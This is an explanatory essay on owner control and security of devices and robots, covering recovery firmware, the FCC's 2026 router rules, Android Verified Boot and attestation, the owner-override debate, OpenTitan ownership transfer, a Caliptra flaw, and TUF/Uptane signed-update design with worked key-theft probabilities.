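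The router has two storage chips. The larger holds the everyday system, which the owner can change freely. The smaller is write-protected and holds a recovery copy of the start-up software. If a change breaks the everyday system, the owner moves a switch to start from the smaller chip and reloads the system from a USB stick. The owner needs no server, account or permission from the manufacturer to do this.

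A recovery copy would also have helped VPNFilter's victims, because a command that erased the main firmware could not have reached the protected chip holding the copy. The Ukrainian power companies whose converters could not accept new firmware had no such copy. But an owner has to know that something is wrong before using it, and a hijacked router usually works normally. The copy also contains any flaws researchers have found since the factory wrote it, so the owner should restore the device offline and update it before exposing it to the internet again.

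Other manufacturers have offered parts of this. OpenWrt's *D-Link DIR-885L* describes a router that D-Link marketed as supporting DD-WRT, and whose recovery mode lets the owner switch between factory firmware, DD-WRT and OpenWrt. D-Link released its last fully supported update in October 2017, then test versions in 2018 and 2020 that fixed two security problems. Owners who want later fixes can switch to OpenWrt.

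### The 2026 restrictions and security updates

The FCC has recently come close to blocking manufacturers' own updates. It keeps a Covered List of equipment that it considers a threat to national security. In October 2025 it barred manufacturers from making "permissive changes", a category that includes many software updates, to approved devices on the list. It added foreign-made drones in December 2025 and foreign-made consumer routers on 23 March 2026, except routers that the defence or homeland security departments had cleared. Owners may keep the routers they have, and shops may go on selling models approved earlier, as Duffy, Slack and colleagues explain in *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States*.

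The two decisions together would have barred security patches for routers already in people's homes, so the FCC waived the ban on the day it listed the routers. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026), issued on 8 May, extended the waiver to at least 1 January 2029 and widened it to cover more substantial updates that protect consumers. The engineering office also promised to recommend that the commission consider making the waiver permanent.

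The waiver covers drones, their critical components and routers. Unitree's robots were added to the list two months later, so the waiver does not cover updates for them. Unless the FCC grants robots a similar exception, a rule meant to protect Americans from insecure foreign machines could stop Unitree from fixing the robots Americans already own. The restriction applies to the manufacturer's approval, so owners who could install independent firmware would presumably have another source of fixes.

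## Phones that accept an owner's keys

A router that accepts any firmware will also accept an intruder's. Google's Pixel phones avoid this by letting the owner register a signing key. The owner can erase the phone, install a different operating system, store the public half of the key that signed it, and lock the phone again. After that, the phone starts only systems signed with the built-in key or the owner's. This mechanism, Android Verified Boot, is a form of secure boot and probably the most complete owner-key system in any mass-market device.

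### Unlocking a phone

The Android Open Source Project's documentation page *Device state* describes two states. A locked phone starts only a system signed with an accepted key and does not let anyone install another. An unlocked phone shows a warning and then starts whatever system is installed. Most phones leave the factory locked, with the manufacturer's public key in storage that nobody can rewrite.

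The Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader* describes the steps for unlocking a phone. The owner first turns on a setting in the phone's menus, which a thief who can't get past the lock screen can't do. The owner then restarts the phone into its start-up program and requests the unlock. The phone displays a warning with "do not unlock" already selected, and the owner has to move the selection with the volume keys and confirm it with the power button. The request fails if nobody responds within 30 seconds, according to the project's *Boot flow*. After the owner confirms, the phone erases all personal data and clears its working memory.

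Unlocking requires a button press because malicious software can send a request but can't press a physical key. Erasing the phone's data protects the owner against someone holding the phone, who could otherwise install a system that ignores the passcode and copies the owner's messages and photographs. The phone is marked as unlocked only after the erasure, so an attacker gains nothing by interrupting the process. The working memory is also cleared because fragments of the previous session can survive a restart.

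Android's compatibility rules make some of this compulsory. For Android 9, the Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity* requires physical confirmation before a phone unlocks. It also requires the phone to store its lock state where the start-up program can detect whether software running in Android has tampered with it. But manufacturers can choose whether to offer unlocking and whether to accept an owner's key.

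### Enrolling an owner key and locking again

An unlocked phone would run an intruder's system as well as the owner's. To prevent this, the owner needs a system signed with a key they trust, either their own or that of a project whose software they want to use. They store the public half of the key in the phone. The Pixel 2 has a small storage area for it, which can be changed only while the phone is unlocked. The owner then locks the phone with another button press, and the phone erases its data a second time. This presumably also removes anything somebody planted in the data while the phone was unlocked.

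The locked phone accepts both the manufacturer's key and the owner's, so the owner can go back to the manufacturer's system later. Android's guidelines say that only the end user should be able to enrol a key, not the factory or anyone who handles the phone on its way to the buyer. Enrolling or removing a key should require physical confirmation, and the phone should display a notice at every start that it is loading a custom system.

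| Start-up screen | What the phone has found | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | Locked phone, system signed with the built-in key | It starts immediately |
| Yellow | Locked phone, system signed with the owner key | It shows part of the key's fingerprint and starts after ten seconds |
| Orange | Unlocked phone, any system | It warns that attackers may be able to reach stored data and starts after ten seconds |
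| Red | Damaged system files, or no valid system | It continues with damaged files only if the user presses a button, and does not start without a valid system |

These screens make it harder for a reseller to pass off an altered phone as untouched, which a reseller could do with a Unitree robot. Someone who buys a used Pixel and sees no warning can be fairly confident that it runs the manufacturer's software, because an altered system would show a yellow or orange screen at every start.

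The protection depends on the buyer knowing what the colours mean. The yellow screen also shows only the first eight digits of the key's fingerprint (32 of its 256 bits), and few people will write them down. An owner who is used to seeing the yellow screen might not notice that the digits had changed. But swapping the key erases the phone, which is much harder to miss.

### Refusing genuine but outdated software

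An old, genuine version of Android still has a valid signature after researchers find a flaw in it. An attacker whose access lasts only until the next restart could install that version, restart the phone, and use the flaw to gain permanent access. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* calls the defence against this attack "rollback protection".

Each signed system carries one or more version numbers, which its developers raise as they fix security flaws. The phone keeps its own copy of the latest numbers it has seen, in storage where it can detect tampering. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* gives the rule:

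rollback_index[n] ≥ stored_rollback_index[n], for every n

Here n counts the positions in the list, since different parts of the system can have separate numbers. If the phone has stored 43 for one part and somebody installs a system numbered 42, the phone rejects it even though the signature is valid.

Rollback protection would have stopped Laflamme and Ruikai from putting older firmware on their Unitree Go2 to use the owners' jailbreak. On a robot whose only route to root access is an old flaw, it takes control away from the owner. A Pixel owner has an official route and loses much less, although a phone locked with a system older than the last one may refuse to start.

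### Who reports to whom

Verified Boot decides what the phone runs. Attestation tells somebody else what that was. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, set out a common vocabulary for it in RFC 9334. In that document, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define three main roles:

- The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself.
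- The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and a set of expected values, and issues a result.
- The relying party uses the result to decide what to do, such as whether to approve a payment.

One party can fill more than one role. A bank might run its own verifier or leave the checking to Google.

The evidence typically comes from measured boot. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a property of the device, from trust, a choice the relying party makes. Two relying parties can accept the same evidence as true and still reach opposite decisions about whether to trust the device.

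The same signed evidence can also serve different people. Cory Doctorow's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (Boing Boing, 2012) contrasts two uses of a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores keys and start-up records. In "lockdown", the chip comes with a list of approved keys and the computer starts only software that matches them. In "certainty", the owner chooses the keys and can use the chip to check whether the start-up software matches them. GrapheneOS, a security-focused Android-based operating system for Pixel phones, supports the second use through an app called Auditor. Owners can use it to check a phone's evidence from another device, which makes them the relying party and gives no information to anyone else.

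Attestation can report the state of a phone's software to its owner or to an outside party, such as a bank, a game company or a manufacturer. A report to the owner gives them more control, because they can find out that something has changed and respond. An outside party applies its own policy to the report, and can reduce the owner's control by withholding a service until they change their software back.

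### A GrapheneOS phone and its bank

After a customer installs GrapheneOS on a Pixel, enrolls the GrapheneOS key and locks the phone, a bank's app can ask the phone's protected hardware to create a key and issue a certificate describing it. Android 7.0 introduced these certificates because remote servers previously had no reliable way to tell whether a key was in protected hardware, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*.

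According to GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*, the certificate also includes the start-up state, the fingerprint of the key that verified the system, the date of the latest security patches, and the identity and version of the app that requested the certificate. A phone with Google's system reports its state as "Verified". The customer's phone reports "SelfSigned", along with the fingerprint of the GrapheneOS key. GrapheneOS publishes the correct fingerprints for 21 Pixel models, from the Pixel 6 to the Pixel 10a.

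The bank's server first checks that the chain of signatures leads back to a root certificate it trusts and that none of the keys in it have been revoked. It then compares the reported fingerprint with the published list. If they match, the bank can conclude that the hardware is genuine, the phone is locked, it started an unaltered copy of GrapheneOS with a known patch date, and the bank's own app is genuine. The bank would learn the same things from a phone running Google's software, apart from the name of the system. It would not learn from either phone whether the system has undiscovered flaws or whether the person holding the phone is honest. The bank also relies on the manufacturer to keep the attestation keys secret, since anyone who extracts one can produce false certificates until notice of the key's revocation reaches the bank's server.

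Many apps never see these details because they use Google's Play Integrity service, which does the checking for them and returns a verdict at three levels: basic, device and strong. A post on GrapheneOS's forum, *App compatibility with GrapheneOS*, explains that the system fails the upper two because Google hasn't certified it. The strong verdict depends on the same hardware certificate that would identify the customer's system, but the bank receives only the failed verdict and refuses the customer without having found anything wrong with the phone.

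GrapheneOS says these apps are "enforcing Google's business interests rather than security", since certification is tied to a licence for Google's apps. The project has an obvious interest in the matter, but part of its case is easy to check. The hardware certificate carries enough information to recognise GrapheneOS, and an app can accept both GrapheneOS and the manufacturer's system. The project also says that Google's service wrongly passes some low-quality phones whose hardware attestation does not work.

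The bank's position is not unreasonable either. Schoen (2004) foresaw it in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles*. He thought it might cost millions of dollars to find out whether an unfamiliar system is as secure as a familiar one. A bank has good reason to pay for this work on the system most of its customers use, but little reason to pay for it on a rare one. The rare system then works with fewer services and becomes rarer, even if nobody wants a monopoly.

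Schoen also pointed out that attestation removes the usual way around the problem, which was to study how a dominant product communicated and write a compatible alternative without permission. If the other side can identify the alternative and refuse it, the alternative works only with the consent of the party that has the least reason to give it. GrapheneOS users can only write to their banks or consult lists such as PrivSec's *Maintained Compatibility List for International Banking Apps*, in which volunteers record the banking apps that work.

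### Should owners be able to change the report?

Schoen proposed a remedy before any of these phones existed, when computer companies were planning to put attestation chips in ordinary PCs. Under those plans, an owner could refuse to send a report but could not send a false one. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) described an early version of the remedy, and Schoen's *Trusted Computing* (2003) developed it for EFF.

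Schoen thought attestation gave other companies too much power. At the time, some banks claimed to require Microsoft's web browser, and customers got around this by making another browser identify itself as Microsoft's. Attestation would make that impossible. The chip's supporters answered that attestation was voluntary, but a customer who needs a service that requires it can't easily decline.

In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen proposed a solution called "owner override". An owner physically present at the computer could make the chip report any software the owner chose, by having it sign a report as if its start-up registers held values the owner had picked. A virus could not do this because it can't be physically present. The meaning of a report would change from "this computer runs the expected software" to "nobody has changed this computer's software without its owner's knowledge".

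*EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), a commentary that welcomes much of the EFF's report, objects that the override makes attestation useless, like "fixing" certificates by letting anyone forge them. It says removing the feature would be simpler. It also argues that truthful attestation would make new services possible, because companies would be willing to send data to computers they could rely on. On this view, the fair comparison is between a world with those services and one without them.

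Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, objected that under the proposal a company could still favour its own software by hiding a shared secret in it. He also objected that the proposal defeated every service that had to guard against dishonest users, including those that had nothing to do with locking out competitors. He suggested instead a legal rule under which reports would always be true, but a company could refuse a computer only for security reasons. He conceded that companies would be tempted to present commercial motives as security ones.

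Schoen accepted from the beginning that override had drawbacks. It would make it impossible to use attestation to stop cheating in online games, or to trust calculations done on a stranger's computer. In his 2004 paper, he answered the objection that override would make attestation useless by listing who would still benefit. Employers could still rely on reports from their employees' computers, because they own them, and services could still warn customers about intruders. For organisations that need to check each other's machines, he suggested that independent parties vouch for particular computers to particular verifiers. He also suggested reports that take a lot of computing to check, which would be practical for a few machines but not for millions of customers. When the industry group behind the chips wrote that a bank might not stay solvent without attestation, he noted that banks were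 managing without it.

Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* also concluded that the override would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. But a bank is a harder case than Schoen allowed, because besides the risk of malware, a fraudster on the telephone can talk a customer into using the override. A bank that worries about this has a legitimate use for a report that the customer can't change. The commentator's forgery comparison is therefore right for that bank, though not for one that only wants to detect intruders.

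Schoen wrote that the companies had resisted the idea, and Android did not adopt it. The owner of a Pixel controls what the phone runs but not what it reports. This nearly meets Bechtold's first condition, that reports be truthful, but not his second, that the reasons for refusing them be limited. GrapheneOS's complaint is essentially that the second condition is not met.

### Phone makers withdraw unlocking

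Android lets manufacturers decide whether owners can unlock their phones, so a manufacturer can remove the option. Huawei stopped issuing unlock codes in 2018, saying it wanted to protect customers from the faults and data risks of unofficial systems. *Samsung may be killing bootloader unlocking on all phones* (Android Authority, July 2025) reported that Samsung appeared to be removing the option in One UI 8, its version of Android. Samsung's US models already lacked it, and the change would extend the restriction to the rest of the world.

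The change affected phones that people already owned. OSnews reported that installing One UI 8 removed both the menu setting and the code in the start-up program that performed the unlocking, so only another update from Samsung could restore it. Owners therefore had to choose between the update and the ability to replace Samsung's software, much as Unitree owners have to choose between a patch and root access. According to SamMobile (2025), unlocking had also let people keep phones up to date after Samsung stopped supporting them.

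SamMobile passed on the view that European radio rules taking effect on 1 August 2025 were the likely cause. This was an inference from the timing, and it doesn't explain why Samsung had already removed the option in the United States. The rules apparently did not force every manufacturer to remove the option, since Google launched the Pixel 10 after that date and GrapheneOS supports that phone.

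Samsung could defend the change on security grounds, since a dishonest reseller can no longer unlock a phone and load it with spyware, and most customers never unlock theirs. Verified Boot already reduces this risk by erasing the phone when it is unlocked and showing a warning at every start. A buyer may still ignore the orange warning screen, but clearer warnings would help that buyer without restricting other owners.

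### Handing a chip to a new owner

On a Pixel, anyone who can get past the lock screen and press the buttons counts as the owner, whereas OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, defines ownership by keys. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* distinguishes the silicon creator, who makes the chip, from the silicon owner, who decides what code it runs. The creator still signs the first rewritable stage of start-up code, and the owner signs everything after it.

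Suppose a company sells a machine containing the chip:

1. The seller wipes its secrets and sends the chip a signed request to unlock. A random number in the request, specific to that chip and that period of ownership, prevents anyone from reusing an old request.
2. The buyer creates three kinds of key, for signing code, for unlocking the chip in future, and for approving the owner after that. The buyer sends the public halves to the seller.
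3. The seller signs the buyer's public keys.
4. The chip checks the seller's signature, erases the seller's software and data, stores the buyer's keys and generates a new secret. This secret gives it a new identity for attestation.
5. The chip restarts with the buyer's software. Only when that works does it disable the seller's keys and lock itself to the buyer.

The seller's keys stay in place until the last step, so a damaged or mistaken set of new keys doesn't ruin the chip. The creator can approve a new owner for an unlocked chip, but it cannot unlock a chip that somebody owns. A manufacturer that used this design could not take a robot back from its buyer. A second-hand buyer would not need the manufacturer's server to recognise them, whereas a second-hand buyer of a Unitree G1 might. A newer OpenTitan draft of the design lists the resale of used equipment as one purpose of the transfer.

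A Pixel owner who loses the signing key for their system can erase the phone and start again, but if an OpenTitan owner loses the unlocking key, neither they nor the chip's creator can move the chip to a new owner. A data centre has staff and secure storage for such keys, but a family that inherits a robot from a grandparent probably doesn't. A household robot would also need something like the Pixel's route, with a physical reset that erases the previous owner's data, though this would make a stolen robot easier to resell.

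OpenTitan also lets a manufacturer disable ownership transfer for a whole product line and fix a single owner permanently. The chip can enforce either the buyer's ownership or the manufacturer's, depending on which version the manufacturer orders.

### When the device moves

Much of this design would work in a robot with little change. A robot could accept an owner's key alongside the manufacturer's, require a button press before enrolling it, and refuse outdated software. But some parts of the phone design assume a device that doesn't move on its own.

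Android checks large parts of the system as the phone reads them, and usually restarts immediately if it finds a mismatch. This delays a phone user by a minute, but a humanoid that restarts while carrying a pan drops the pan and falls over. A robot would have to stop using the damaged software, put down what it is holding, and sit or lie down before restarting. The code that does this must be separate from the system that failed the check.

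Erasure also protects people less on a robot than on a phone. It works well for a phone owner because the worst loss is usually private data. Erasing a robot protects its maps and recordings, but not a visitor who meets the robot after someone has removed its force limit. The visitor may also have missed the warning screen because they were not in the room when the robot started. A coloured light that stays on while the robot moves would be a better warning, as long as the root of trust controls it. Otherwise, altered software could turn it off.

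A button press is weaker proof that a human is present when the robot has hands and could press the button. Humanoid designers would need to put the switch where the robot can't reach it, or use a removable key that the owner keeps elsewhere. Guests and children can also reach a robot more easily than a phone in someone's pocket, so the robot needs an equivalent of a phone's lock screen.

Each motor controller also has its own firmware, so a report that covered only the main computer would miss the parts that set the force. Birkholz and colleagues describe a "composite device," in which one lead component collects evidence from the others and passes it on. Their example is a large network router with many cards, but a robot with twenty joints has the same structure.

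Birkholz and colleagues also describe using attestation to let dangerous equipment accept commands only from a device whose software it can check. Inside a robot, the motor controllers could ask the main computer for evidence of what software it is running before obeying it. They would not have to refuse every command when that evidence was missing. Birkholz and colleagues note that a system that can't prove its state can be given fewer privileges, so the controllers could let an owner's experimental software move the arms slowly and reserve full speed for tested software. This would restrict owners less than secure boot and would act before an accident, unlike a record that investigators read afterward. The owner would still depend on whoever decides which software counts as tested.

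Another of their examples would work against owners. A manufacturer can encrypt a trained model and release the decryption key only to a device that proves it runs approved software, to keep the model from customers, among others. A robot could then accept the owner's key and run the owner's system, but lose the ability to walk or fold laundry.

Owner override is harder to defend for robots. Schoen's examples concerned companies that wanted to know about a customer's software for commercial reasons. A visitor, a second-hand buyer or an accident investigator has a better claim to know whether someone has altered a robot's force limits. A sensible rule would require truthful reports about the firmware that limits force and speed, and let owners keep the rest private. A manufacturer could then refuse a warranty claim for an altered motor controller without learning which assistant program the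 household uses.

### Flaws in the root of trust

All of these arrangements depend on the lowest-level chip reporting accurately. In a 2003 report, Schoen asked how owners could know that a manufacturer had built such a chip to its published specification, since the chip handles secrets and could leak them in ways that are very hard to detect. Outsiders can inspect open designs such as OpenTitan, but that doesn't prove that a particular chip matches the design.

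Open designs can also contain mistakes. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for processors in data centres. NCC Group (2023) audited it for Microsoft, but problems have turned up since. According to Modern Robotics, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's AI models can do, reported on 2 December 2026 that Claude had found a flaw in Caliptra that now has a patch. In the same work, Claude found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when pointed at a body of code without hints. Other people can run similar searches, including people who won't report what they find.

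A publicly catalogued Caliptra flaw, which may or may not be the one that Anthropic reported, shows how serious such a mistake can be. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11835* describes how an attacker could alter firmware after the chip verified it but before the chip loaded it. Attestation still reported the original firmware's fingerprint, so a remote verifier would have received a correctly signed but false report. The attacker first needed to control another processor in the same system, which limits the danger, and OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity.

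The faulty code was in Caliptra's read-only memory, in versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1, and not even the manufacturer can rewrite it. A corrected design protects chips made afterwards. In a finished chip, the manufacturer can at best work around the fault in the layers above. If it can't, the owner of a robot built around that chip would have to replace the part.

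## Car software updates with divided authority

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that control the brakes, engine, door locks and so on, whereas a phone has one main system to check. Different suppliers write the software for these units, and the carmaker distributes it. A humanoid robot with a processor in every joint has much the same structure.

In 2015 security researchers took control of a Jeep, including its steering and brakes, over the internet, and Chrysler had to recall 1.4 million vehicles. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos, 2018) notes that Chrysler sent owners a USB drive containing the repair, presumably because it could not update the cars remotely. Remote updates would have been much quicker, but anyone who takes over a remote update channel can reach every car at once.

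### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature check stops forged software, which would be an improvement on Unitree's unsigned updates. It fails if somebody steals the signing key or gets the signing machine to sign a malicious file. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) reports that both may have happened to Linux distributors in August 2008. An intruder broke into the server that signed Fedora's software and may have obtained the key. Fedora then sent out a new key in a package signed with the old one, which anyone who had stolen the old key could also have done. Red Hat kept its key in hardware from which only someone physically at the machine could extract it, but an intruder still got malicious versions of a widely used program signed. Red Hat had no secure way to make its customers' computers reject those versions.

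An attacker can also do harm with genuine files. In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies an old version with a known flaw. Android phones guard against this by storing version numbers. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps resending an old but genuine response from the update server, so the car never detects that a fix is available.

Genuine files can also be incompatible with each other. If a humanoid's left leg runs new firmware and its balance program is a version behind, the robot may fall even though the manufacturer signed both. An attacker can cause this mismatch without a signing key. Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues (2016) point out in *Uptane* that someone who can block messages inside a car can let some units update and stop others. A power failure halfway through an update can have the same effect.

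### Four kinds of key

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) to limit the damage from a stolen key. It grew out of the updater for Tor, the anonymity network, and it divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role signs the list of keys that every role may use, including its own.
- The targets role signs the list of approved files, with their sizes and fingerprints. It can let a supplier sign for that supplier's files only.
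- The snapshot role signs a record of which lists belong together, to prevent mismatched combinations.
- The timestamp role frequently signs a short note that identifies the latest snapshot.

A device starts with the timestamp note and follows it to the snapshot, the targets list and finally the file. Every signed list has a version number and an expiry date. The device rejects a list with a lower version number than the last one it saw, which prevents rollback. It also rejects an expired list, so an attacker can keep resending an old list only until it expires.

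A role can also require signatures from a minimum number of keyholders, called a threshold. The deployment guide for Uptane, the project that adapted TUF for vehicles, gives the example of five out of eight keyholders for the root role and three out of four for the targets role. Keyholders should keep these keys offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. A threshold adds no security for keys that a server uses automatically, because an intruder on that server gets all of them.

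Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do after stealing enough keys to sign for a role and intercepting a device's update requests:

| Role whose keys the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates until another signed list expires |
| Snapshot | Nothing |
| Targets | Nothing |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide updates for a time and combine files that don't belong together |
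| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install malicious software |
| Root | Replace all the other keys and install malicious software |

If someone steals keys from any role except root, the root role can sign a new list that leaves out the stolen keys. If someone steals enough root keys, the manufacturer needs some other trusted channel to its customers. Uptane's guide recommends bringing affected cars to a dealer after most serious thefts, since it is hard to be sure that a compromised unit has accepted a remote repair.

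### Two repositories for each car

TUF works well when everyone installs the same software, but carmakers need to choose updates for each car according to its parts and the software already on it. A server has to sign these choices automatically, so its key must be online, where an intruder can use it. A key kept offline is safer, but staff can't retrieve it each time a car requests an update.

Uptane uses both kinds of key, in two repositories. The Image repository lists all approved software, and people sign its targets list with offline keys. The Director repository runs automatically and decides what each car should install. An update proceeds as follows:

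1. Each unit in the car signs a report of the software it is running. The main unit, called the primary, sends the reports to the Director.
2. The Director checks the reports against its database, selects software that works together and signs a list for that car.
3. The primary downloads the Director's list and the Image repository's list. It goes on only if the size and fingerprint of each file match in both.
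4. The primary passes the lists and files to the other units, which make their own checks before installing anything.

An intruder who controls the Director can choose only from software that the Image repository has approved. The intruder could still choose an old version or one meant for a different part. The Uptane standard therefore recommends that the Image repository also sign a list of compatible hardware and a release counter that rises with new versions.

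Some units are too weak to check everything, so the standard lets them check only the Director's signature, which it calls partial verification. An intruder who controls both the Director and the car's primary unit can make these units install malicious software. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend full verification for any unit that could endanger the people in the car. This is difficult for a robot's joint controllers, which are often small but control how much force the robot applies. They would need a stronger chip or have to remain closed to remote updates. The 2016 paper by Kuppusamy and colleagues suggests that units unable to do either kind of check should accept updates only from someone physically present.

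Uptane cannot stop an attacker from blocking updates altogether. Its standard also does not cover physical tampering with units removed from the car, or malicious code that gets into a file before the carmaker approves it. In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues tested version 2.1 by computer against eight security properties and nine kinds of attacker, concentrating on units that do only partial verification. They found the five known flaws and six new ones, which let attackers block updates or cause cars to install the wrong updates. Uptane's standards body accepted the findings and suggested changes to the documents.

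### Who uses Uptane

The Uptane project says that several major carmakers have adopted Uptane but names few users, citing the industry's secrecy. Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system for cars, includes an Uptane client. Lorch and colleagues list Toyota, Honda, Ford, Nissan, Mercedes and Audi as users of Automotive Grade Linux, but this doesn't show that any particular model uses the client. HERE Technologies and Airbiquity sell update services based on Uptane, and Torizon offers one for industrial devices. Another company on Uptane's list removed the Uptane checks from its version of the client for customers who wanted something simpler.

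Uptane's *About Us* page mentions robotics among the newer fields but names no robot makers. The standard covers ground vehicles, though it suggests that connected devices and autonomous aircraft could use the same design.

### A worked example: stolen keys

Suppose that each signing key has a 5% chance of theft during a robot's life, and that the thefts are independent. The 5% is only for illustration, since Samuel and colleagues warn that nobody can measure this risk well. Writing *p* for 0.05, the chances that a thief can sign software for a given robot are:

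- one key: p = 5%
- any two of three keys: 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.73%
- a manufacturer's key and an owner key, where either suffices: 1 − (1 − p)² = 9.75%
- a manufacturer's key and an owner key, where both must sign: p² = 0.25%

By these figures, letting an owner key work on its own nearly doubles the risk, and requiring both keys almost removes it. But the figures describe one robot, and thefts of the two keys have very different consequences. The manufacturer's key works on every robot it has sold, while each owner key works on one. In a fleet of 10,000 robots with 10,000 different owner keys, the possibilities look like this:

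| Who must sign | Risk to one robot | What happens across the fleet | Chance that nobody can sign, if each key has a 5% chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer only | 5% | Usually no robots, but a 5% chance of all 10,000 | 5% |
| Owner only | 5% | Almost always about 500 robots | 5% |
| Either | 9.75% | Usually about 500 robots, but a 5% chance of all 10,000 | 0.25% |
| Both | 0.25% | Usually no robots, but a 5% chance of about 500 | 9.75% |
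| Two of three manufacturer's keys | 0.73% | Usually no robots, but a 0.73% chance of all 10,000 | 0.73% |

The manufacturer-only and owner-only rules each expose 500 robots on average, but under the manufacturer-only rule one theft could let an attacker take over 10,000 robots in one evening. A thief would need to steal 500 separate keys to control 500 robots under the owner-only rule, and few criminals would do that.

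An owner key that works by itself adds risk for individual owners but does not increase the chance of losing control of the whole fleet. Owners can reduce their risk by keeping the key offline and choosing a robot that also requires a button press. The manufacturer can reduce the risk to the fleet by requiring several of its own keys.

All this depends on the keys being independent. If every owner stored their key in the same phone app, a flaw in that app would be as dangerous as the theft of the manufacturer's key. Samuel and colleagues similarly warn that if a small organisation has to manage many keys and stores them together, requiring a threshold of keys protects no better than requiring one.

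### When both must sign, either can refuse

Requiring both signatures gives the most protection against key theft but the least against key loss. If at least one key is lost (a 9.75% chance in the table), nobody can repair the robot's software. Either key holder can also block an update by refusing to sign. The manufacturer might reject the settings an owner needs for another company's replacement motor, or stop signing updates for a model it wants people to replace. An owner might reject a patch for a flaw that lets the robot attack its neighbours.

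One way around this is to require two of three keys, with the third held by someone such as an independent repair association. The owner and the association could then keep the robot working if the manufacturer closed. Based on the figures above, a thief would have a 0.25% chance of getting both the manufacturer's and the association's keys, which would give them control of the whole fleet. The Uptane standard already supports requiring several signers to agree, but the manufacturer chooses them.

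### Can an owner direct the updates?

Uptane normally divides the keys, but the carmaker runs both repositories. Uptane's guide states that dealers, mechanics, fleet operators and owners have no say unless the carmaker allows it, and describes several ways to do so.

A fleet operator, such as a car rental company or an army, can run its own Director while the carmaker keeps the Image repository. The operator then decides what each vehicle installs and when, but can choose only software the carmaker has approved. For more security, vehicles can also require approval from the carmaker's Director. An intruder then needs to control both Directors to install incompatible software, but the carmaker and the operator must agree on every update.

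The guide also lets an owner or mechanic log in and propose a different set of updates. The carmaker can reject the proposal, and the exchange ends after a set number of attempts. This could help an owner postpone a new feature, but it doesn't help an owner install software that the carmaker rejects.

The last option is the most similar to the owner key on a Pixel phone. An owner can replace the list of trusted repositories and the root keys, and the vehicle then takes its updates from the owner's repositories. Uptane leaves this up to the carmaker, which can prevent it by storing the keys in a protected chip.

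These checks can also interfere with repairs. A replacement unit has its own key, even if it is the same model, so the Director may treat the repair as an attack. The guide suggests that authorised mechanics report the change by telephone, email or a private website. It does not settle how to handle parts from other companies. Excluding them from remote updates would be easiest, according to the guide, but older cars depend on such parts, and a Massachusetts repair law may take the decision away from carmakers.

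If an update makes a robot worse, its owner may want to return to the previous version, but a raised release counter prevents this. The guide offers a reasonable compromise of raising the counter only when older versions are dangerous. The owner can then switch between versions with the same counter, but only with the Director's approval.

### When the manufacturer stops signing

A car keeps working when its carmaker's signatures expire. Uptane's guide says that a unit should still be able to start its existing software. But in the guide's example, most of the Director's lists expire after about a day. If the servers close, cars that follow the standard's checks cannot install anything once those lists expire, even software that the carmaker approved years earlier.

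Uptane's protection against freeze attacks also blocks updates after a manufacturer goes bankrupt, because a device can't distinguish a bankrupt manufacturer from someone blocking its messages. An owner who kept a copy of the last official release could not reinstall it through Uptane. A workshop might be able to reinstall it by cable, because the standard does not cover that method.

A manufacturer that plans ahead can hand over control. When the root role changes its keys, enough holders of both the old and the new keys must sign the new list. A company closing down could sign one last root list naming the keys of a successor, a repair association or a group of owners. A robot stored for three years could still follow the change, because it checks the expiry date only on the newest root list. Units that do only partial verification would need new firmware containing the new keys.

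The handover has to happen while the company can still sign. If signing requires five of eight keys, the company cannot hand over anything once four key holders have left with their keys. The companies that most need a handover are also the most likely to be losing staff.

To remain updatable if its manufacturer fails, a robot could accept updates signed with the owner key alone after, say, a year without a valid message from the manufacturer. Uptane has no such rule. To exploit it, an attacker would have to block the robot's connection for a year and also steal the owner key. Owners who keep their robots offline for privacy could also install updates without the manufacturer's approval after a year, which seems harmless as long as the limits on force are protected separately.

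### Replacing the algorithm itself

An attacker can sometimes get a signing key without breaking into the manufacturer's systems. In RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the signing key. Every robot contains the public key, so an attacker could buy one robot, read out the number and try to factor it without the manufacturer noticing.

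In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit number of this kind. By the usual formula, factoring a 1024-bit number takes roughly 200 times as much work, and factoring a 2048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one. This method therefore doesn't threaten robots with 2048-bit keys. It may threaten an older machine with a 1024-bit key fixed in its chip, and the manufacturer can't lengthen that key with an update.

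Machines that stay in use for ten years or more also have to withstand cryptographic weaknesses discovered after they are built. Samuel and colleagues note that researchers have several times found faults in key-generating programs that affected thousands of keys in use and often let an attacker recover the private key quickly. A large enough quantum computer would also break RSA. In 2024 the US standards agency approved ML-DSA, a signature method meant to resist such computers, but it relies on newer mathematics that may turn out to have weaknesses of its own.

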